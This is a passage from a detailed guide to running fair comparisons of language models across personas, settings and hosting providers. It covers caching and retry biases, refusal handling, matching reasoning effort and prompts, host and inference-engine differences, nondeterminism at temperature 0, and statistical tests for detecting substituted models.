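The next thing to cut is the number of runs. Going from five to two leaves 2,400 answers and usually loses less precision than dropping 60 of the 100 questions, because the answers within a cell resemble one another. If that isn't enough, the team can drop a whole persona or model. Without the 75-year-old, the matrix has 4,500 answers at five runs and is still complete. Dropping the gardener instead would remove the team's only irrelevant-attribute control.

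If the team does cut questions, it should cut the same ones for every model and persona. Promptfoo can sample tests at random with a fixed seed, which selects the same tests each time. The team should sample from the 100 questions before adding the personas, because sampling from the 400 question-persona pairs would give the nurse some questions that the gardener never gets.

Accidental gaps are worse than planned cuts. Suppose Model C advises seeing a doctor in 90% of its answers to 50 questions about serious symptoms and 30% of its answers to 50 about mild ones, for an average of 60% (invented rates). If its host fails on 20 of the serious questions, the average over the remaining 80 is (30 × 90 + 50 × 30) / 80 = 52.5%. Model C then looks 7.5 points less cautious than a model that behaves the same way but has no missing answers. The team should rerun the missing cells. If that is impossible,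 it can compare all the models on the remaining 80 questions, which treats the models equally but gives mild symptoms more weight.

When a whole combination is missing, such as Model C with the nurse persona, the team can't infer its results from the other combinations, because the persona may affect Model C differently from the other models.

### Faults that bias the results without an error message

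A response cache saves each answer and returns it when the harness repeats the request, whereas prompt caching still generates a new answer. A response cache saves money while someone is testing the scoring code. But if it doesn't distinguish between runs, the harness gets one answer per cell and copies it into the other four runs. Each rate then seems to be based on 500 answers when it is based on 100, and rerun noise appears to be zero.

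Inspect and promptfoo both cache each run separately, although Inspect has a setting that turns this off. But with promptfoo's defaults, a team that reran the whole evaluation a week later to check its findings would get its old answers back and find perfect agreement. Promptfoo's *Caching* recommends adding `--no-cache` when every run must be fresh. In a home-made harness, the cache might also ignore the persona. It would then return the no-persona answer in all four conditions, and the measured persona effect would be exactly zero.

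This fault is easy to find in the logs. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes a field in Inspect's record of each model call that shows whether the answer came from the cache. Other signs are long answers that match word for word, response times close to zero and one response ID attached to several runs.

If one model runs in the morning and another at night, any change between those times looks like a difference between the models. Ordinary changes in server load may do little more than add noise, as in the GPT-4.1 data mentioned earlier, but the effect of a software update or a faulty server doesn't average out. Capacity can also change during the day. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* notes that this makes it hard to choose a fixed number of connections, and a slow period can cause extra timeouts for whichever model is running.

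To check for this, the team can plot the start time of every request by model and persona. If the times for two models barely overlap, the team can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the models or from when they ran. UK AISI's *Parallelism* strongly recommends running several models at once for speed, since each provider has its own connection limit. This also improves the comparison, because the models' request times overlap more.

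The same problem arises when a team adds a model to an eval set a month after finishing it. The team should rerun a sample of the old models' cells alongside the new ones to see whether the old models' answers have changed.

Promptfoo's *Rate Limits* explains how to set the number of retries for a single provider, including to zero. If the team turned off retries for Model A's host but left them on elsewhere, only Model A would have missing answers. They probably wouldn't be missing at random, because long answers take more time and fail more often.

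Retries can also cause bias even when every host gets the same number of them. Suppose half of Model C's answers are long and half are short, and that, to use invented rates, 80% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones advise seeing a doctor. The true rate is 60%. If a strict time limit stops every long answer and the harness retries until one gets through, it records only short answers and the measured rate is 40%. The problem is hard to spot because the retries leave no gaps in the table. Setting the time limit high enough for long answers to finish prevents it.

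The team should therefore count the attempts behind each answer and compare the counts across models and personas. Inspect records the retries for each model call. But by default, an eval set deletes the logs of a task's failed attempts once the task succeeds. The `--no-retry-cleanup` flag keeps them.

An empty answer can mean that the host took too long, that a safety filter blocked the request or that hidden reasoning used up the token limit. If an analyst counts all of these as refusals, a model on a slow host will seem to refuse more often than it does. Promptfoo marks a timeout as an error. If the whole evaluation runs out of time, Promptfoo also marks every remaining test as an error, including tests it never sent.

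Refusals can look like ordinary answers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that when a Claude 5 model's safety classifiers decline a request, the service returns a normal response, and Inspect shows the stop reason (the field recording why the answer ended) as "content_filter". Inspect then sends the response for scoring, and it typically gets zero, as a wrong answer would. In the running example, zero means "does not advise seeing a doctor". If a model declines in its own words, the stop reason may look normal, and only the text will show the refusal.

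To separate these cases, the team should tabulate errors and stop reasons for each model and persona before looking at any scores. It should also check which model answered. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request, Inspect can optionally pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, and it records the switch in the log. Without filtering on that record, the team would count some of Opus's answers as Fable's.

A limit on output tokens can cut an answer off before it is complete. In the running example, this could remove the advice to see a doctor, which often comes at the end. The limit most affects models that write long answers and personas that make answers longer. Promptfoo's example comparison of GPT, Claude and Gemini limits each model to 1,024 tokens. That is plenty for the riddle in that example, but a reasoning model could use it up before finishing a health answer.

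When answers are cut off at the output limit, the logs give the limit as the stop reason, and many answers have exactly the same number of output tokens. The fix is to raise the limit and rerun all five runs of every affected cell. Replacing only the cut-off answers would leave too few long ones, because some replacements would happen to be short while the short originals stayed. Inspect can mark chosen samples as invalid, and the eval set then reruns them.

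### What each record has to contain

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to send the same requests again, apply a new scoring rule and look for the faults above. Each answer needs these fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the answer | Question ID, persona label, run number, unique ID |
| Rerun the request | Exact model name, host address, all settings, full text of every message, random seed for the order, versions of the harness and its packages |
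| Rescore the answer | Full text of the answer, stop reason, the judge's name, settings and instructions, the judge's full output |
| Find faults | Name of the model that answered, start and end times, token counts, number of attempts, errors, whether the answer came from a cache, request and response IDs |

The harness should write a record with a unique ID for every attempt, including failures. The ID matters when the team merges files from several sessions, because the same combination of question, persona and run can then appear twice.

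Inspect saves most of these fields automatically. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists them, including the version of the evaluation code and a flag for uncommitted changes. Inspect doesn't identify which part of a prompt is the persona, so the team has to supply that label as a task argument or in the dataset.

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail. The missing requests matter because Inspect drops settings that a model rejects, such as temperature for Anthropic's models, and only issues a warning, so the host may not receive all the settings the user typed. The option `--log-model-api` keeps every call but makes the log files larger.

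Once the answers are saved, you can score them in a separate step. Inspect's `--no-score` option collects answers without scoring them, and `inspect score` later applies any scoring rule to the log. Promptfoo can also score saved outputs without calling the model. If a person corrects a score, Inspect's editing function keeps the original and can record who changed it and why.

Inspect can export the configuration from an old log as a file that reruns the same evaluation. Answers can vary between runs, so the team should compare the new answers with the variation among the original five runs before concluding that the model has changed.

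## Making the same prompt mean the same thing to every model

The same prompt can create different conditions for different models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually makes Claude Fable 5.1 skip its hidden reasoning, but that in Anthropic's tests Claude Fable 5.2 kept reasoning at medium effort and above. An evaluator who put that line in a shared prompt would be comparing a model that mostly doesn't reason with one that does.

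The settings, the tools, the interface and the text around the question can all cause similar problems. For some of these, it is fairest to give each model something different.

### The text around the question

The invented team sends every model the same system prompt, "You are a health information assistant", but interfaces don't all put standing instructions in the same place. Microsoft's sample code for OpenAI's reasoning models sends them as a "developer" message, while many other interfaces use a "system" message. The team should use the label each interface requires and keep the wording the same. If one model has no place for standing instructions, as with four of the seven that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested, the team could put the sentence at the start of the user message for every model.

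Software then joins the messages into one text, using a format called the chat template, which marks where each message begins and who wrote it. Each family of models learned its own template in training, so treating models equally means using each one's own, even though the resulting texts differ. Hosts apply the template automatically, but not always correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, lists outdated templates among the reasons a model's score can differ from the one its developer reported. Some templates also insert a default system prompt if the request has none, so it's safer to send one than to leave the field empty.

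The French government's compar:IA website shows how unequal system prompts can get into a large dataset. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and by February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the open-weight models (those anyone can download) at first ran without a system prompt, while the proprietary ones typically came with default instructions. The problem became obvious when the site added Chocolatine, a model that needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. The site now treats models more consistently, but the older votes are still in the data. Termignon and colleagues say only that the difference may have disadvantaged open models in some contexts.

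They also point out that nobody outside a company can check whether an answer came from the model alone. The service may have rewritten the prompt, sent it to another model or used a tool. An evaluator can't remove these hidden steps and can only record the date, the endpoint and whatever the response reveals.

Chat apps can add their own system prompts. Anthropic publishes the one Claude Fable 5.1 uses on claude.ai and in the Claude apps, and a developer's own program doesn't send it unless someone copies it in. If the team pasted its questions into one company's app and called the other models from a program, it would be comparing a finished product with models on their own. Testing only apps is reasonable if the team wants to know what the public sees, but apps are harder to automate and may change without notice.

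### How much the wording of the instructions matters

Even a simple multiple-choice test has no standard wording. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries present it:

| Library | System message | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | None | Yes | 0 (for hosted models) |
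| OpenAI's simple-evals | Depends on the model | Yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | No | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | No | 0.5 |

The simple-evals library uses a one-sentence system message for GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.1, a long one for two Claude models and none for reasoning models. So two models tested with the same library may have had different instructions.

Epoch AI tested whether this matters by running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. This suggests there is no large effect, but 6 points on this test is only about 12 questions, so a real effect of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed. The test also used a reasoning model and questions with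 correct answers. Whether a model adds advice to see a doctor is more a matter of habit, and I expect the prompt's wording to affect it more.

Many prompts tell the model always to answer, so that every reply can be scored, but this instruction can change the results a great deal. In a 2026 experiment with 11 models, some of the 291 tasks had no valid answer, and the right response was to say so. An instruction to answer every question with a letter, and never to claim a lack of information, lowered accuracy in eight of the models, even alongside a harmless system message about a quality audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 26.9 points from 84.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 2.2 points from 84.7%, which was not significant. The instruction widened the gap between these two models from 0.7 points to about 25.

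An instruction that affects models this unequally is a separate treatment, so results from a shared prompt that includes it reflect both the model and the instruction. Gemini recognised an unanswerable question without the instruction, so its result with the instruction doesn't show that it lacks that ability. The instruction ruled out the correct response, so the score partly reflects which models gave the instruction priority.

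In the running example, "Always give a direct answer" could have a similar effect. Some models might leave out a referral to a doctor because they treat it as a failure to answer, while others might include it. The team should omit the instruction, or run a sample of questions with and without it.

### Temperature, reasoning effort and length

EleutherAI's default temperature of 0 is no longer an option for the newest large models. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature, along with top_p and top_k, two settings that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. Google Cloud gives the same advice for Gemini 4. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove temperature and top_p unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Luna offers but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The team could therefore run Luna at temperature 0, but only with its reasoning switched off.

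If the harness sends a temperature anyway, the result depends on the model and the route. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for some values. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the model ignores a custom value, and OpenRouter ignores it for Claude Opus 4.7. A logged "temperature 0" may therefore never have taken effect. If any model in the matrix doesn't accept a temperature, the simplest policy is to leave it unset for all of them and let the repeated runs average out the randomness. Some models may then vary more from run to run than others.

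Default reasoning effort differs even between models from the same company. Anthropic sets Claude Opus 5.5 to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a team that switches from Opus to Fable without setting the effort will raise it. At Google, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon default to medium, and Neon and Hydrogen to high. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon can all run at medium, so a comparison of those three could set them all to that level.

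Gateways such as OpenRouter can change the effort on the way:

- OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026. Anyone who used it to compare low and high effort before then was probably comparing a condition with itself.
- Vercel's shared effort setting turns "low" into low and every other level into high on Gemini 3 models. Google's own OpenAI-compatible interface keeps medium as medium, according to Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3*.
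- Anthropic's own service has reasoning switched on by default for Claude Sonnet 5, at high effort. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that reasoning stays off there unless the request turns it on.

The team can catch most of these faults in a pilot by sending the same questions at low and high effort and comparing the number of reasoning tokens. If the counts are about the same, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.

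Published comparisons often mix effort levels too. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 41.1%. According to the labels, Fable ran at "xhigh", a level above high, and Carbon ran at medium. Medium is Carbon's default, so the comparison may be fair for someone who uses the defaults, but it doesn't show how much of the 8-point gap would remain at equal effort.

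The same output token limit also allows different amounts of text on different models, because they divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the same text produces roughly 30% more tokens than it did on models older than Claude Opus 4.7. A limit of 1,000 tokens on the newer model therefore holds about as much text as 770 on an older one. Hidden reasoning also counts towards the limit, so a low limit that worked for Claude Fable 5.1 with a line discouraging reasoning can leave Fable 5.2 no room for an answer.

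The token limit should be high enough that no model reaches it. OpenAI suggests reserving 25,000 tokens, which would fit within the lowest cap among the large models discussed here (32,768 tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon when the answer arrives all at once). If the team wants short answers, the prompt should ask for them in the same words for every model and persona.

### Tools, interfaces and filters

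A health question needs no tools, so the invented team can switch them off for every model. If one model could search the web and another couldn't, the comparison would partly be between one model's search results and the other's memory.

That option isn't available for tests of agents, because the task requires tools. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software problems, each working inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences that large can reverse the order of two models. Epoch AI recommends using one simple, standard scaffold to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out the most a model can achieve.

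The programming interface can matter almost as much. Many companies imitate OpenAI's Chat Completions interface so that the same program can call any of their models, but these copies may lack some features of the company's own interface. Epoch AI cites MiniMax, a developer that reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and its Chat Completions version. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface.

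The MiniMax figure was reported by the developer itself and comes from a test with many turns. One plausible cause is that the model's earlier reasoning was lost between turns. The invented team asks single questions, so there is no earlier reasoning to lose and the risk is smaller. But the problem could return if the team conveys a persona through an earlier conversation in which each model writes its own side. In that case, the harness should pass each model's reasoning back to it in the form its developer specifies. If the team writes the whole conversation in advance, there is no reasoning to pass back.

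GPT-6 Astra accepts plain questions through Chat Completions but requires Responses for tool calls. Each developer's own interface is a sensible default, but the shared interface is worth testing on a sample if it would save a lot of work.

Some models now also reject two older ways of making answers easy to score. One is prefilling, where the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's answer. The other is forcing the model to call a tool with set fields, such as "see a doctor: yes or no". Claude Fable 5.2 rejects both, and Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an error for prefilled answers. Anthropic explains that a forced tool call would skip the model's reasoning, and that the model would then write its working into the tool's fields. If the team forced the format for one model and only requested it from another, the first might have less chance to reason. Scoring free-text answers afterwards,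 as in the running example, avoids this problem.

Filters that screen prompts and answers are harder to equalise because they vary by model and host. Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers cover more categories than Claude Opus 5's and can decline a request under the category "bio". A question about botulism could conceivably trigger a filter on one model and not the other. Google Cloud warns users who move to a newer Gemini model to check whether the default content filters have changed.

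Whether to count a filter as part of the model depends on the question. A company choosing a chatbot should keep the filter settings its customers would have and count each blocked answer as a result. A researcher interested in the model's own behaviour should set the filters to equivalent levels where the hosts allow it, and report blocked requests separately.

### When developers change their own methods

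Taking some results from developers' published tables saves money, but they may not be comparable because the companies change their methods between releases. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.7, at maximum effort. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 tasks, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure problems.

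Some of these changes matter more than others. The number of trials affects an average's precision but doesn't push it up or down. We can calculate limits on the effect of the missing tasks. A hypothetical score of 70% on 477 tasks would become 66.8% on all 500 if the model failed every missing task, and 71.4% if it solved them all. We can't do the same for reasoning and tools. A rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could come from a better model, from switching on reasoning, or from both, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

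Rerunning every model is safest. If that costs too much, the team should keep published scores out of the matrix and show them separately with their settings.

### The same settings or each model's recommended settings

There are two defensible policies. One gives every model the same settings wherever they exist. The other runs each model as its developer recommends.

Identical settings rule out obvious alternative explanations for a difference between models. If two models both ran at medium effort with no tools, tool access can't explain why their results differ. Identical settings also limit how much the evaluator can adjust the set-up for each model. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test, and if a team spends a week improving Model A's set-up and an hour on Model B's, Model A will probably score higher.

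One reason to run each model at its recommended settings is that a shared value may suit one model and handicap another. Google strongly recommends keeping the default sampling settings for its Gemini 3 models because it optimised their reasoning for those defaults. Most customers probably keep the defaults too, so the results describe the models as people use them. The same reasoning-effort label can also produce different amounts of reasoning. At "medium", for example, Model A might use 400 reasoning tokens per answer and Model B 2,000 (invented figures).

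Neither policy is neutral, since a developer can choose a default that makes its model look better but costs the user more. I prefer to start with identical settings for anything written in words and for reasoning effort, and to use the developer's default where no common value exists, as with temperature. The results should then include the tokens and cost per answer.

Recommended prompts need more caution than recommended settings. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result. In a test with one message per user, a reply that only asks how long the pain has lasted would count as not advising the user to see a doctor. OpenAI offers prompts that encourage the model to proceed with the task, but one of them includes "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers". In this test, that instruction could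 cause the same problem as the request to skip disclaimers in the team's first draft of the nurse persona. It would be better to record clarifying questions as a separate outcome for every model.

The choice of policy is usually a bigger problem for comparisons between models than for persona effects. If a setting raises a model's rate equally with and without the nurse persona, the increase cancels when the team subtracts one rate from the other. But the increase may be unequal. In the earlier invented table, the nurse persona lowers Model A's rate from 80 to 70% and Model B's from 60 to 20%. Suppose both models ran at medium effort, but the recommended level is medium for Model A and high for Model B. At high effort, the persona lowers Model B's rate from 68 to 48% (also invented). Model B's persona effect shrinks from 40 points to 20, and the interaction from 30 points to 10. The claim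 that Model B is far more sensitive to the nurse persona would then hold only at medium effort.

Running both policies is worthwhile when the conclusion is meant to apply to the models in general and the policies give at least one model different settings. Agreement between the two sets of results strengthens the conclusion. If they disagree, the team should report both, because the finding depends on the settings. A company that already knows how it will deploy the model should instead test the exact settings it will use.

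In this example, the second policy adds only 400 answers to the original 6,000, because only Model B needs new runs and each question is run once under each persona. That is enough to show a change as large as the one above. The team can add more runs if the two sets of results seem to differ by less.

### What to fix, match and record

In the table below, "fix" means using the same value for every model. "Match" means choosing values that have the same effect, even if the values differ. "Record" applies to whatever the team can't control.

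| Layer | Treatment | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question, persona and format instructions | Fix | Send exactly the same words. Leave out "always answer". |
| System or developer message | Fix the words, match the role | Put the same text wherever each interface expects standing instructions. |
| Chat template | Match | Use each model's own template, and record its version if running the model yourself. |
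| Hidden instructions and routing | Record | Note the endpoint and date. Don't mix chat products with programming interfaces. |
| Temperature, top_p and top_k | Fix if every model accepts them | Otherwise leave them unset for all. |
| Reasoning effort | Match | Set it explicitly, check that it takes effect, and record reasoning tokens. |
| Output limit | Match | Set it high enough that no model reaches it. |
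| Tools and scaffold | Fix | Use none, or the same set for every model. |
| Programming interface | Match | Prefer each developer's own, and test any shared one on a sample. |
| Input and output filters | Match where adjustable | Record every blocked request and any switch to another model. |

In the running example, the team sends its one-line system prompt to all three models, leaves temperature unset, asks for medium effort and allows 25,000 output tokens. It switches off tools and keeps the default filters, because it wants to know what ordinary users would receive. Before the full run, it sends ten questions to each model and reads the raw requests and responses to confirm that the settings arrived.

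## Checking which model is answering

On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, saw the change in their monitoring data and confirmed it in the company's changelog. A matrix built from requests sent before and after that date would have had answers from two models in one row, even though every request used the same model name.

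That was a full name with a version number. An alias is a short name that a developer points at its latest version, so the model behind it is meant to change. Even when the model stays the same, its answers depend on how the host runs it.

### What a model's name leaves open

An open-weight model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the host chooses how precisely to store them. Lowering the precision (quantization) saves memory and money but rounds the weights more coarsely, because a 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 in a 16-bit format. The host also chooses the inference engine, the software that does the arithmetic, and sets the maximum length of prompts and answers. The engine may apply the chat template and fill in any settings missing from the request. A gateway such as OpenRouter can send successive requests to different hosts, each with its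 own choices.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the engine alone matters. They ran five open models on five engines and a reference library, keeping the weights, precision, prompts and hardware the same and the temperature at 0. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems:

| Software | Accuracy |
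|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Two hidden defaults explain most of Ollama's deficit. It added a start-of-text token to a prompt that was already complete, and removing the token raised accuracy by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Switching that off raised accuracy by 11.7 points.

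Differences in rounding remained after Pape and colleagues had dealt with the defaults. Individual optimisations moved scores on the GPQA-Diamond science questions by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, in no consistent direction. These shifts were small enough that the engine rarely changed which model scored higher. But the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines.

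A strange result from a model may therefore be caused by its host. One paper found DeepSeek R1's written reasoning hard to read. The post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* argues that the reasoning is usually perfectly legible when the host has set the model up properly, and that some hosts on OpenRouter haven't. Others dispute this explanation, and the obvious way to test it is to run the same questions on several known hosts.

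### Lost answers and changed answers

Epoch AI compared hosts by running five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond: gpt-oss 120B (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 Instruct. It averaged four runs per host. Scores differed between hosts for every model, and there were several causes:

- Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, especially requests for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
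- Some returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, which also cut answers off.
- Amazon Bedrock never received the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. (For its published benchmarks, it normally makes sure no errors remain.) Counting failures as wrong answers is reasonable for judging a host's service, but the score then combines lost answers with changed ones. Lost answers, which the first three problems cause, never arrived in full. Changed answers, which the last problem causes, arrived but differed from what the model would have said elsewhere.

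Hosts also served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says new releases often have bugs that developers and hosts fix over time. Rate limits also affected GLM-4.6 the most, so lost answers may explain some of its poor results. An evaluator who tests a model in its first week should expect to repeat the tests later.

The invented team can separate the two problems by counting them. Suppose three hosts each receive 500 requests for Model B with no persona (invented figures):

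| | Answers returned | Advise a doctor | Rate among returned answers | Rate if lost answers count as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host X | 500 | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| Host Y | 400 | 240 | 60% | 48% |
| Host Z | 500 | 240 | 48% | 48% |

Hosts Y and Z look equally bad in the last column. Host Y needs its missing requests rerun, but more runs on Host Z would just confirm that its model or settings are different. When answers are missing, it's safest to compare hosts only on the cells they all completed.

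Hosts also differ in ways that matter more to a customer than to an evaluator. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, define a hosted model as a "service object" with eight parts:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p the host, π the interface it supports, W the usable context length (how much text fits in a request), C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. The study's data come from the last quarter of 2025. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, but speed, context length and error handling varied much more. On average, 12.2 of the 18 hosts tested supported OpenAI's interface for a given model, and only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Some hosts reported success while returning an empty body or an error message, which a harness that doesn't check responses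 would save as an answer. The share of responses slower than an undisclosed threshold ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others.

Li and colleagues report that routing requests between hosts cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. Several of them work for AI Ping, the measurement and routing service that supplied the data, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equivalent, so the cheaper route may have returned worse ones. For a matrix, t is the most useful of the definition's eight parts, but an evaluator should add the numerical precision and the default settings, which the definition doesn't list separately.

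### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

As described earlier, changes in batch size can alter a hosted model's answer even at temperature 0. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

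In the first sum, the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the huge number. A token's score comes from many additions, and the server may group them differently when it processes 200 requests together than when it processes five. It would produce the same scores given exactly the same batch, but customers don't control who else is using the server.

In the company's experiment, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this raised the time for a test job from 26 to 42 seconds, which helps explain why not all hosts use this software. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a seed controls the random draw between tokens but not the arithmetic behind their scores (*The Token Not Taken*,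 2026).

The problem is common on hosted models. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments at temperature 0 with fixed seeds, in which hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time and locally run models 95.6%. One changed word counts as a failure in that test, but short labels vary too. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to have eight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts, so choosing a single host would have removed less than half of it. The labels never varied on the researchers' own hardware.

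A perfectly repeatable result can still be wrong. In the experiment by Pape and colleagues, Ollama's 61.9% and the reference library's 78.5% stayed the same across all 12 random seeds. Five identical runs on one host show that its rerun noise is low, but they can't reveal a wrong default that affects all five.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

Because honest hosts vary, the team can't expose a substitute model by finding one answer that differs. It has to compare whole sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this that needs only the text:

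1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted reference and to the endpoint, several times each.
2. For each prompt, calculate how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. The most effective measure they found simply counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token.
3. Calculate the distance: D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the endpoint set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).
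4. Pool the answers, shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" among the answers to each prompt, and recalculate D. Do this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. A low value means that the labels matter, so the two sets probably come from different distributions.

In an invented example with one prompt and one-letter answers, the reference answers A, A, A, B and the endpoint answers A, B, B, B. Within each set, 3 of the 6 pairs match, and between the sets 6 of the 16 pairs match, so the distance D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a distance of 0.25 or more. The p-value is 34/70, or 0.49, so the difference could easily be chance. If the reference had answered A four times and the endpoint B four times, D would be 2. Only 2 of the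 70 divisions give a distance that large, so the p-value would be 0.03.

Gao and colleagues mostly used a variant that draws many extra samples from the reference instead of shuffling labels. In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It detected 8-bit versions of Llama-3 70B every time but flagged 8-bit Gemma-2 9B in only 6% of trials, no more often than it flagged the unaltered model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also finds that whether text reveals reduced precision depends on the model and the prompts.

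In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving four Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. One host's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues report that no host saw the results before publication. These endpoints are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about today's hosts.

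A failed test shows that the text differs, but the difference may not affect the outcome being measured. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two hosts explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. The team should therefore also compare the rates at which the two endpoints advise seeing a doctor.

### Newer tests and partial substitution

A dishonest host could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. An honest host's text can also differ from the reference if the host uses a different temperature, repetition penalty or default system prompt. A useful test has to detect the cheaper model without flagging these differences in settings.

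Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this by running the claimed model themselves and measuring how surprising it finds each answer:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

The surprisal sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token t, Hₜ is its expected value and σₜ² is its variance. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole set of answers centre on zero. This corrects for most differences in honest hosts' settings, because those differences shift the scores of all the answers together. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. In one set-up, more than 7 such answers out of 200 would raise an alarm.

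On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At that level of substitution, Model Equality Testing and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a later method that ranks each answer among reference answers to the same prompt, both had zero power. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods and calibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings, so these results don't show that the older tests miss complete swaps.

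API-TAIL can miss version drift. With longer answers, it almost never detected the previous release of the same model when the substitute answers came from the developer's own platform, even if they made up a quarter of all answers. The method also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

### Watching for changes over time

To check only whether an endpoint has changed, you can compare its outputs with its own earlier ones. In their monitoring study, Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely first token of the response, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They find these prompts by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one first token. They sample five such prompts 50 times each for a baseline, then three times each at every later check.

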